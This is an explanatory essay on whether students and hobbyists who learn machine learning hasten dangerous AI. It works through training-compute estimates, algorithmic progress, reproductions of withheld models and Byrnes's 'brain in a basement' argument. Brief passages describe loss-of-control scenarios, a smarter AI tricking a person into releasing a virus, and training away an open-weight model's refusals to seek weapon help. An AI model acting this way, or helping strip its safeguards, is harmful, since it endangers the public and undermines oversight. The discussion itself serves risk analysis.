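# Whether Individuals Outside Frontier Labs Can Contribute to Dangerous AI by Learning Machine Learning

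## What the worry is and who it concerns

Some people who study machine learning, the branch of computer science behind systems such as ChatGPT, worry that doing so will help bring about dangerous AI. For example, a student might take an online course and, after a couple of weeks, train a small language model that produces passable English sentences. The student doesn't work in the field or plan to publish anything, but after reading the news about AI, wonders whether the exercise has brought a catastrophe a little nearer.

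Dangerous AI here means AI that could cause a catastrophe, either because people lose control of it or because someone deliberately uses it to do harm. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. An outsider is a hobbyist, student or independent researcher who does not work for a frontier lab. Academics with a university computing cluster are a separate case because they have far more computing power than a hobbyist but far less than a frontier lab.

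### What the student did

A language model is a very long calculation that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The calculation contains adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In a new model these are random, so its first predictions are useless.

Training improves them. A program feeds the model a passage, takes the probability p that the model gave to the actual next token, and computes the loss, a penalty equal to −log p. The loss is about 0.7 if p is one half and about 6.9 if p is one in a thousand. The program then works out which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, and moves the parameter a small step that way. It repeats this over a large collection of text. The model learns grammar and facts such as the capital of France without anyone writing them in, because they help it predict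 the next token. Its makers find out what it can do by testing it afterwards. Frontier labs add later stages in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards success, but their training starts with the same loop that the student ran.

Compute is the amount of calculation that all this takes. Researchers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one addition or one multiplication. A common rule of thumb for the training of a language model is

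C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 100 million parameters and a billion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10^17 FLOP. That sounds like a lot, and it is a minute fraction of what a frontier lab spends.

Once training ends, the model's parameters are stored in a large file. Anyone with the file and a suitable computer can run the model without repeating the training. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access. Others publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, for instance by training it a little further on new examples. So a student may have a copy of a model far stronger than any they could have trained.

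### Why some researchers expect a catastrophe

The idea that AI could wipe out humanity has circulated among researchers for years; NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* points to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the online forum LessWrong. It reached a much wider audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'*.

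The argument that people could lose control of AI does not assume the AI is malicious. Developers might give a system a broad goal, such as protecting the environment, that leaves out much of what people value. In a weak system this is a nuisance, but a system that plans better than its operators and can act through computers, money and laboratories might pursue the goal at people's expense and keep them from stopping it. People could also deliberately misuse AI to help them make a biological weapon or carry out cyberattacks on a much larger scale. The two risks can also overlap. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, suggests in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a much smarter system could trick a human into building and releasing a virus.

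Many experts are unpersuaded. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that a scientific claim must be open to disproof, and she does not think these predictions are. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, made a narrower objection about one scenario, the making of a pathogen. He said it depends on getting the sequence, temperature and order of many steps right, and that the most likely result is failure. Figures like Hubinger's are also personal judgements, with no series of past cases to check them against. But a learner doesn't have to settle the dispute, because even a modest chance of catastrophe raises the question of who is increasing it.

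### Where people voice the worry

Much of the open discussion takes place on LessWrong and its sister site, the Effective Altruism Forum. In 2022 Yonatan Cale started a LessWrong thread, *Will working here advance AGI?*, on behalf of software developers who did not want to destroy the world by accident and could not tell which employers to avoid. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.)

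One commenter replied by ranking jobs from most to least harmful. The worst was capabilities work, which makes AI systems able to do more rather than making them safer, at Google Brain, DeepMind or OpenAI. Pioneering research at a more general company such as Facebook came second. Work on general-purpose tools for machine learning came third, including programming frameworks like PyTorch, specialised chips and companies like Scale. Earning money for the parent companies or investing in them ranked far lower. The commenter thought anyone further removed than that was probably doing net good if they gave a reasonable share of their income to charity or to alignment work.

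This list doesn't include private study or rebuilding a known model at home. The omission proves little by itself, because Cale had asked about employers. But the commenter also gave a general rule, which was to stop making or contributing to research that pushes the boundary of AI, and a course exercise doesn't do that.

Someone else in Cale's thread came closer to condemning study, comparing AI research to Napoleon's army and advising readers not even to learn skills whose main buyer was that army. The advice covered hardware, operating systems, compilers and issue trackers, but exempted people who would be at a serious disadvantage if they abstained. Even this objection to learning is based on who will pay for the skills.

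Logan Zoellner recommended the opposite, which was to work wherever you will get as good at machine learning as possible. Zoellner saw AI progress as a tragedy of the commons, in which a person who abstains gives up a career and changes almost nothing. A small group might solve alignment, however, and a skilled person has a better chance of belonging to it. A reader who was about to begin master's research, and was choosing a career based on it, asked why others disagreed. The reply was that working at the frontier labs is a pretty sure way to get unfriendly AGI faster, and that there are lots of other ways to build skills. Zoellner and the person who replied therefore did not disagree about learning outside the labs.

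The worry also appears in a footnote to *Which ML skills are useful for finding a new AIS research agenda?*, by a software engineer hoping to find a direction in AI safety. The engineer had spent about 13 days catching up on mathematics and machine learning, including building and training GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI first released in 2019. The engineer learned that GPT models accept only a limited number of tokens in a prompt and have other problems "that I can imagine trying to solve", and added a footnote after the word "imagine": "I don't intend to advance ML capabilities".

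Others face the question when choosing a career. In *Give me career advice*, a computer science student due to graduate in 2026 considered research at a top lab but noted that it went against their values, since they would probably speed up AI. Outside the forums, Andy Matuschak wrote in *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?* that he wanted to see AGI in his lifetime but feared that the models' abilities were growing much faster than anyone's ability to deal with the harms. In *UCLA's AI company ties come with responsibility* (2026), a column in the student newspaper Daily Bruin, Amelia Zai urged students and faculty who build AI in partnership with companies to reckon with the risks, but she did not ask anyone to drop a course.

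In *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, a LessWrong writer called 307th uses the term "individual withdrawal" for the resulting behaviour, in which people stay out of AI, or withhold their own safety research, for fear of hastening dangerous systems. 307th thinks nearly all of it is counterproductive, and mentions young people who skip a doctorate in AI because they would have to publish a paper. It is hard to know how common withdrawal is, because the post gives examples but no count, and one commenter complained that it overgeneralised. The post also reproduces a second ranking, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, whom a reader had asked to rate activities ranging from jobs at major labs to hobbies and chats about the cool aspects of AI models. Mowshowitz called capabilities work, and funding it, maximally bad and applications somewhat less bad, but did not rate hobbies separately.

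About ten years ago, a LessWrong commenter wrote that nobody, to their knowledge, sincerely believed superintelligence was so close that any machine-learning professor trying to lower an error rate might suddenly get the Earth covered in paper clips. (Paper clips are the stock example of a pointless goal that an AI pursues without limit.) The one exception they could think of was a badly informed Reddit user who thought machine-learning researchers would destroy everyone. In 2025, another reader found this deeply ironic. The irony applies to only half of the remark, because serious researchers do now expect superintelligence soon, and expect it from deep neural networks. But the success of the frontier labs, with their enormous training runs, does not show that an ordinary researcher could stumble into superintelligence during an ordinary experiment.

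### Three things "contribute" can mean

That old exchange and Cale's thread are about different fears, though a student who reads both could easily confuse them. The Reddit user seems to have feared that researchers would build the fatal system themselves. For the student, this would mean losing control of the model on their laptop, or an improved version of it. Whether that could happen depends on what one person can train with the compute they can get, and on whether a new kind of algorithm could make that much compute enough.

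Cale's developers were afraid of helping others build dangerous AI sooner, which forum writers call advancing or shortening timelines. For example, an outsider might find a better training method that a frontier lab adopts, and dangerous AI might then arrive sooner than it otherwise would have. The harm is that people working on safety have less time. In *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*, Rob Bensinger sets out the view of Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that individuals who choose not to shorten timelines help the world even if nobody else does the same. How much they help depends on their counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. If somebody else would have published the same method a month later, the outsider brought it forward by only a month.

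A person can also misuse or mishandle an existing model, which takes no discovery and very little training. Someone could download an open-weight model, train away its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and ask it for help with a weapon. Or someone with no ill intent could give a model control of accounts and machines without adequate limits, and the model could then cause damage. In both cases, another party has already paid for the compute that made the model capable.

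### From private study to employment

Activities differ, too, in how much of a learner's work ever reaches other people. It helps to put them on a scale.

| Activity | What it involves | What other people get from it |
|---|---|---|
| Private study | Courses, textbooks, papers, exercises | Nothing |
| Private reimplementation | Writing and running one's own version of a technique that someone else devised | Nothing |
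| Publishing results | A paper, blog post or forum comment | An idea, or the knowledge that something is possible |
| Releasing software | Code, tools or trained weights | Something they can use at once |
| Employment | Paid work for a frontier lab or one of its suppliers | The person's labour, for as long as they stay |

The student with the small language model is in the first two rows. So are most people who follow a guide such as *Levelling up in AI safety research engineering*, which takes learners from training a simple network on a standard exercise to reimplementing core algorithms "from scratch". At that level the guide also has learners start a public portfolio, but the techniques in it are already known.

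Publishing matters more when the results are new. Bensinger grants that unpublished capabilities work still shortens timelines, because information leaks, but thinks it may shorten them much less than published work does. He also advises against announcing that something can be done, even without revealing the method. That makes sense, because other researchers can pursue a goal with more confidence once they know it is reachable.

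For software, a comment on *A BOTEC estimating the effects of an AI capabilities project* (a BOTEC is a back-of-the-envelope calculation) suggests asking whether researchers at the big labs would use the tool and work faster with it. The project was an engineer's side project to automate part of coding, which critics had said would speed up AI. The commenter replied that the main risk comes from moving the frontier of research, which is basically the work of the big labs. The average project, the commenter thought, might even slow things down by distracting people, though it might also draw more of them into the field. The poster accepted that an estimate for the average project was not very informative about this one. Another reader complained that the case against the engineer was so broad that it would apply to every improvement in computing.

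Whether the worry applies to an employee depends more on their daily work than on their job title. In Cale's thread, the commenter who ranked jobs exempted teams doing genuine alignment research inside the labs, and a former member of OpenAI's alignment team defended its work. The writer who brought up Napoleon, however, suspected that such teams add to the danger.

The scale is suited to judging whether someone might help others build dangerous AI sooner. It is a poor guide to the risk of misuse and mishandling, because a person taking a course can download a powerful model that same week and let it act without supervision from the same laptop, without publishing anything.

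## What a learner can train on home hardware

The student's small language model took about 6 × 10^17 FLOP to train, which a good gaming computer can do in about two hours. Someone more determined could run the computer for a month or a year, and the fear of building a dangerous system at home depends on how capable a model that would produce.

### A month on one gaming card

A home computer trains a model on its graphics card, or GPU, which performs thousands of multiplications at once. NVIDIA's RTX 5090 is one of the fastest that gamers can buy. NVIDIA's product page, *GeForce RTX 5090*, advertises 32 GB of memory and 3,352 "AI TOPS", or trillions of operations per second. According to HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs*, this is the peak speed for 4-bit numbers, using a shortcut that skips half of the multiplications. Training a language model usually needs 16-bit numbers,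 for which the peak is 209.5 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, one sixteenth as much. Actual training is slower still, because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Well-written code can realistically sustain 80 trillion FLOP per second (8 × 10^13), about 38% of the 16-bit peak.

A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so the card can do

8 × 10^13 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 2 × 10^20 FLOP

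The student then has to choose between a bigger model and more text. A common recommendation, from a 2022 DeepMind paper, is about 20 tokens for each parameter. If D = 20N, the formula C = 6ND becomes C = 120N², and 2 × 10^20 FLOP is enough to train a model of about 1.3 billion parameters on 26 billion tokens.

Such a model just about fits on the card. Standard training uses roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the program stores running averages of past adjustments as well as the parameter itself. A model with 1.3 billion parameters therefore needs about 21 GB of the 32 GB available. A model ten times as large would need over 200 GB, so a hobbyist would be limited by memory as well as training time.

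Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* equates 10^27 FLOP with training GPT-2, the model that the software engineer rebuilt, a million times. That puts GPT-2's original training at about 10^21 FLOP, which would take the gaming card about five months.

With newer methods, the card would probably need much less time to match GPT-2. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models using the published recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about 35 hours on the gaming card. They compared the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions and found that better text had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. The gains overlap, so the combined factor was about 15, rather than the 44 that multiplying them would give. If the same factor held for a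 model the size of GPT-2, the card could match GPT-2 in about ten days.

### The distance to a frontier model

Frontier labs rarely say how much compute they use, but Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, did in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026. He said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

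In a year, the gaming card does about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. It would take 40,000 years to reach 10^26, or about 15,000 years even if it always ran at its theoretical peak. Hobbyists who pooled their cards would need 40,000 of them to finish within a year. At 575 watts each, the cards would draw 23 megawatts, and the group would have to link them with a very fast network. For comparison, Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025.

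The true figure for a particular model could be well above or below 10^26. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that many of the models used "considerably less", and notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later, reward-based stage of training. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong user, replied that because Kaplan said "most", the largest Claude models may have used more, and considered 3 × 10^26 for one of them. The card would need 4,000 years to train a model that used a tenth of Kaplan's figure, and 120,000 years for one that used Nesov's.

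### How fast better methods close the gap

Kaplan attributed the low figures to rapid progress in algorithms. This is less comforting for the student, because a method that reduces the compute Anthropic needs might eventually reduce what a hobbyist needs too.

In an Epoch AI newsletter, Anson Ho collected estimates of the rate of software progress, which he defines as the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, whether from better algorithms or better data. His best guess is that the requirement falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

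Suppose the compute required keeps falling by a factor of r each year and the hobbyist keeps the same card. Running for a year, the card now supplies 1/40,000 of the compute required, so the hobbyist would have to wait log(40,000) / log(r) years before a year-long run was enough.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Years until the card could match a 10^26 FLOP model of 2026 |
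|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | Patel and Han's small-scale experiments | 23 |
| 2× | Bottom of Ho's range | 15 |
| 10× | Ho's best guess | 4.6 |
| 50× | Top of Ho's range | 2.7 |

Less than five years is surprisingly short, but the target is a model from 2026, and the frontier labs will use the same improvements with far more compute. If a model of that strength can cause a catastrophe, the labs will have had one for years before anyone makes it at home. Home training would increase the number of people who could make one. For example, Ho says that if software progress is fast and easy to copy, then soon after frontier models can help novices develop biological weapons, novices will have enough compute to train those models themselves.

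The estimates behind the table are weak, as Ho admits. Companies often don't publish their training compute, so researchers fit trends to a handful of models. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that implies efficiency improves by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, per year. A 2024 paper that Ho co-wrote falsely assumed that all labs have equally good software at any given time, and the economist Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho still thinks "several times per year" is about right, because different approaches roughly agree. For instance, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a standard test of knowledge, which implies a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

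Some of this progress also depends on larger models that someone else has to train first. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. Ho mentions DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model BERT using 3% of the training compute. Researchers usually leave the large model's compute out of the total, which makes distillation look extremely efficient. A hobbyist could also use distillation, but could not get ahead of the labs that way.

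### Improvements that need scale

A yearly rate of gain measured on large models may also be wrong for small ones. If an old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and a new method needs only C/f, the compute-equivalent gain is f. For example, a new method that needs half the compute has a gain of 2×.

Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that f changes with the size of the training run, while for others f stays about the same. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a new design might give a gain of only 1.1× in a run of 10^20 FLOP, about two weeks on the gaming card, but 4× in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

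*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) explains that the benefit of multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique from 2019, was not obvious until models grew, because researchers first tried it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago also added three improvements that work at any size to a reduced version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, for a combined gain of about 3.5×. He estimates that the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, gives a gain of 10 to 50× in large runs.

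*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain Ho's 2024 estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

They began with ablations, experiments in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system to measure its contribution. They replaced components of a small modern Transformer with older versions, including the rule for adjusting the parameters and the method for tracking word order. Each time, they measured the compute needed to reach the same loss. Most components gave a gain of less than 2×. All the changes since the LSTM, the leading design before the Transformer, gave a measured total gain of 7.9×, compared with the 21.7× expected if the individual gains had multiplied.

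Gundlach and colleagues had not tested some other improvements, so they took estimates from earlier papers: about 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, up to 3× for better training text, and about 1.6× for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these estimates by the gains from the improvements they did test gives about 76×. So for small training runs, they could account for a gain of less than 100× over the whole period, far less than 22,000×.

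Their explanation for the difference is scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and plotted the loss against the compute. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a lower loss it needed 29 times as much. They fitted a curve of the form

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C the compute, A a constant and 1.9 the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. In other words, ten times more compute removes about 19% of the remaining loss for a Transformer and 14% for an LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage keeps growing. When the team reversed four of the main changes that developers had made to the Transformer since 2017, the exponent barely moved, to 0.089.

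Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers gave a gain of 352×. Dividing compute better between parameters and text gave another 3.7×, because developers had been following a 2020 paper (first author Jared Kaplan) that recommended too many parameters and too little text. All the other improvements together gave 2.6×. These gains multiply to about 3,360×, and the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of that, counted in powers of ten. Many summaries, including Ho's, use an earlier version of the paper, in which the total was over 20,000× and seemed to explain nearly everything. The newer total leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

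Even the 3,360× figure is very uncertain. The experiments took three days on eight older GPUs, and the team extrapolated the results over roughly five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, and one way of doing the calculation gives a range from 17× to over 2 million×. The LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning, since researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs. There is good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale within the tested range, but the size of that advantage at the frontier is mostly an extrapolation.

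The "less than 100×" figure also doesn't apply to our student. Gundlach and colleagues calculated it for runs of about 10^15 FLOP, which the gaming card finishes in 12 seconds. A month-long run at home is large enough to benefit much more from the Transformer.

The faster rates in the table may be too fast for a home card. If future improvements resemble the Transformer, companies with more compute will gain more from them, and the wait will be longer than 4.6 years. Davidson argues that scale dependence probably inflates the labs' measurements only slightly, because a lab compares each new model with one from a few months earlier that used perhaps a third as much compute. That argument is reasonable for a lab, but it doesn't cover the student's card, which is behind by a factor of 40,000 in compute.

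Patel and Han suspect that carefully chosen text, by contrast, helps small models most, since they have little capacity to waste, while a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text. But even with better text included, they measured an improvement of only 1.57× a year, in experiments small enough for anyone with a gaming card to repeat. Those experiments did not cover reinforcement learning or text written by other models, which have driven much of the recent progress, so 23 years may be too long an estimate. Better graphics cards would also shorten the wait. All of these rates describe improvements to current methods, so they don't show whether an entirely different algorithm would need only one GPU.

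### Rebuilding what others have published

Many learners reimplement a method from a paper on a small scale rather than trying to train the largest model they can. This teaches them a lot but normally gives nobody else a new ability. The frontier labs can read the same paper, and have staff who could rebuild the method in days. The resulting model is also much weaker than ones anybody can download. Even if the learner puts the code online, people are usually already using several other versions.

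However, when a lab has announced a result but chosen to withhold the model or method, a person who rebuilds it and publishes their work makes it available to others.

In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. That June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had built his own 1.5-billion-parameter version using free computing time from Google and would publish it. After talking to OpenAI and to safety researchers, he decided not to. In his essay *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, he explained that his decision had more to do with future systems than with GPT-2. He expected somebody to eventually build something truly dangerous, and he thought researchers needed to be used to holding things back by then. He argued that this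 would be impossible if a lab that withheld a model could expect a stranger to release a copy. His model turned out to be considerably worse than OpenAI's.

In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing from Google. They argued that withholding it would achieve little because many other people could do the same. OpenAI had said that month that several organisations already had the means to train such a model. It published the full GPT-2 in November and said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Gokaslan and Cohen had given the public a model of that size less than three months before OpenAI did, and no catastrophe followed. OpenWebText, the text collection they made for the project, is the 2019 starting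 point in Patel and Han's experiments.

The GPT-2 episode shows that outsiders could rebuild a withheld model within months, though they needed far more compute than they had at home and got it from Google. We can't learn much about releasing a dangerous model from GPT-2's release because GPT-2 was too weak, and Leahy's argument was about later systems.

A more recent example is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI introduced the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, but hid its full reasoning from users and did not publish the training method. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with its weights and a description of its training. Ho finds it less surprising that DeepSeek caught up so quickly if software improves several-fold each year, especially if DeepSeek also relied heavily on distillation.

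Researchers with much smaller budgets followed. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, most of them at universities and non-profit institutes, published *s1* at the end of that month. They took Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it on only 1,000 questions with worked reasoning generated by one of Google's models. They also made it reason for longer by automatically adding the word "Wait" when it was about to stop. The training took 26 minutes on 16 data-centre GPUs, and the resulting model beat an early version of o1 on competition mathematics.

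This is the exception in practice, because *s1* published a cheap way to do something that OpenAI had kept private. But its 26 minutes of training relied on the compute Alibaba had already spent on the base model, and on worked reasoning from Google. DeepSeek had also published R1 less than two weeks earlier, so most of what *s1* revealed about building a reasoning model was already available.

At about the same time, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley reproduced part of R1's training for less than $30. Their project, TinyZero, used reinforcement learning to teach a model with 3 billion parameters to solve a number puzzle, and the model learned to check its own attempts. The project is much closer to what a hobbyist could do at home. DeepSeek had already published the method, so TinyZero was an ordinary reimplementation.

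## Whether a new kind of algorithm could make home hardware enough

The estimates of how long a home graphics card would take to catch up all assume that developers will keep improving language models. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, instead expects somebody to find a different kind of learning algorithm that could reach human level on about one gaming card. If he is right, the student's lack of compute is no safeguard, and someone outside the frontier labs could discover that algorithm.

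### The brain in a basement

The idea is older than language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI as a threat to humanity, used to describe a small team building a program that improved itself. The program would go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little hardware. People called this sudden rise "foom" and the program a "brain in a box in a basement". The program would not care whether humans lived, and the world would not have prepared for it.

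The scenario began to look dated once a handful of companies were training the best models in enormous data centres. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has said that one reason to doubt Yudkowsky's judgement is that Yudkowsky expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry.

*Foom & Doom 1* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) defends a version of the basement story. Byrnes estimates that probably more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance disagree with him, because they think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence (AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every domain).

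Byrnes takes the human cortex as proof that a fairly simple and general learning algorithm exists. He thinks language models lack this algorithm and will never acquire it. He expects that once somebody works it out, about one gaming GPU will be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch, and that only 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate the first impressive result from superintelligence. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train one. Unlike Yudkowsky's argument, his does not depend on the AI improving itself, although he thinks it might.

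### Whether the brain runs a simple algorithm

The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes regards the whole cortex as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random. His second argument for this is that the instructions for building a brain have to fit into a rather small genome, and evolution had little time to change them between chimpanzees and humans. Yet people with the same brain design went on to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which anyone needed on the African savannah.

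This is good evidence that a machine could have such abilities, but much weaker evidence that the algorithm is simple or still undiscovered. One commenter on Byrnes's post cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. The commenter added that several recent alternatives to the Transformer match it but don't do much better, which suggests that they share a limit and that most gains come from scale. Another reader replied that these designs might share a limit because they take the same general approach, which is what Byrnes would expect.

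A different objection is that AI might improve gradually as researchers work out how the brain does things. Natural selection normally keeps a change only if it is useful by itself, so the brain probably combines many separate innovations. If there are 20, researchers might find them one at a time. Byrnes answered that an incomplete version would do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody would be impressed until the work was nearly finished. Another reader compared this to copying a modern steam engine. Engineers developed it from cruder engines that worked, but a copy built piece by piece may not run until the last piece is in place. The same could be true of the brain, but nobody knows how many pieces there are.

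One objection is that someone would already have found such a powerful algorithm if it existed. Byrnes conceded that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a lot of money at stake. But he gave examples of ideas that people could have had much earlier, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also suggested that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might turn out to be elegant in hindsight, even though nobody had proved this 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers despite a $1 million prize.

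### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis changes

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted it.

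Byrnes's narrow point still holds, since talented people had missed the proof for 167 years. But his example now also shows that such a discovery can come from inside a frontier lab. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge used an internal version of Claude. Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician working without AI, had a 940-page draft of a different proof, but he said it was far from ready.

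The proof also counts against the prediction in Byrnes's post that language models would remain research tools, in the same category as PyTorch or Google, and would never be researchers in their own right. In a letter that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he guided the work to the right setting and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", which is much more than PyTorch does for a researcher. In August, Anthropic had already described how Claude, when asked to attempt the hypothesis, failed but produced a related new result and offered to write it up.

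Byrnes expects language models to fall short because he thinks they get most of their power from imitating human text, which makes them capable quickly but naturally limits them to existing human knowledge. In an early 2026 interview, he conceded that he was probably surprised by how much they could do, and said he was no expert on their latest abilities. He had also stopped predicting that they would "plateau", because they might keep improving in some respects without ever matching the brain in others.

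Byrnes still expected language models to struggle more as tasks became less like anything in their training data. He also thought they could not build on their own ideas over years, as a scientist does. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so anything new has to fit into the text it is currently reading, whereas a person's brain keeps changing as they learn. He imagined sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years with no new training data, and doubted that they would invent language, mathematics and a global economy, as humans did in a comparable position.

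The Riemann proof is a fairly direct test of his claim about novelty. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recounts that in March 2026 Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said mathematicians were pretty sure a proof would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. In October an OpenAI model proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told the Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, that this earlier proof combined many things people had already toyed with, but that the proof by Alpöge and Claude looked completely different to him at first glance.

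Byrnes can still defend his position. In the interview, he had allowed that a language model might come up with a new mathematical concept if existing knowledge had brought it within reach, but he denied that it could absorb the concept and keep building on it for months. Understanding AI also notes that the skill needed to prove the hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. Byrnes's own example of what AGI should be able to do is to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, which is a very different task.

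So the proof doesn't refute him, but it makes "never" much harder to defend, and he does little to defend it in his post. He considers the objection that language models will reach superintelligence before any rival, but replies only that he doesn't believe they ever will, that he won't argue for this, and that everyone will probably find out quite soon. If he is wrong, the frontier labs will reach superintelligence first with their data centres, and work on home hardware will matter much less.

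### How little compute it might need

Byrnes bases the figure of one gaming GPU on his view of which computations the brain performs. He also says the new kind of AI would need a thousandth of the training compute developers were using for language models in 2022. For comparison, he cites GPT-4, which took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the new AI would need about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

That would still take the student's gaming card a long time. At 8 × 10^13 FLOP per second, it would run for

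2 × 10^22 / (8 × 10^13) = 2.5 × 10^8 seconds

or about eight years. Byrnes suggests "many months" for someone with only one card, so his own figures differ by roughly a factor of ten. He actually expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which are data-centre GPUs, and to finish in a couple of weeks. If each H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, ten of them would need about two months.

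A factor of ten is a small discrepancy for a guess about an algorithm that nobody has found, and it makes little practical difference because anyone can rent GPUs. One commenter on the post estimated that a human brain does roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP of computation over a lifetime, which would take the gaming card 120 years. But the commenter estimated that renting this much compute cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. At the 2025 price, Byrnes's 2 × 10^22 FLOP comes to about $13,000. Many small companies, university groups and even hobbyists could afford that, so his figure of tens of thousands of actors is reasonable if he is right about the compute and the algorithm is public.

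He does not defend his compute estimate in this post, but refers readers to an earlier post. He points to the different scaling curves for LSTMs and Transformers as evidence that one method's compute requirements need not carry over to another. But the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, so it is a poor precedent for an algorithm that needs only a single graphics card.

Another commenter argued that FLOP is the wrong thing to count. A brain has an enormous number of connections, many of them long, and GPUs are much better at arithmetic than at moving data. The commenter cited an estimate from OpenAI's model o3 that matching the brain's connectivity would take 5,000 modern GPUs. The commenter had not checked this figure, so it deserves little weight, but the general point is sensible.

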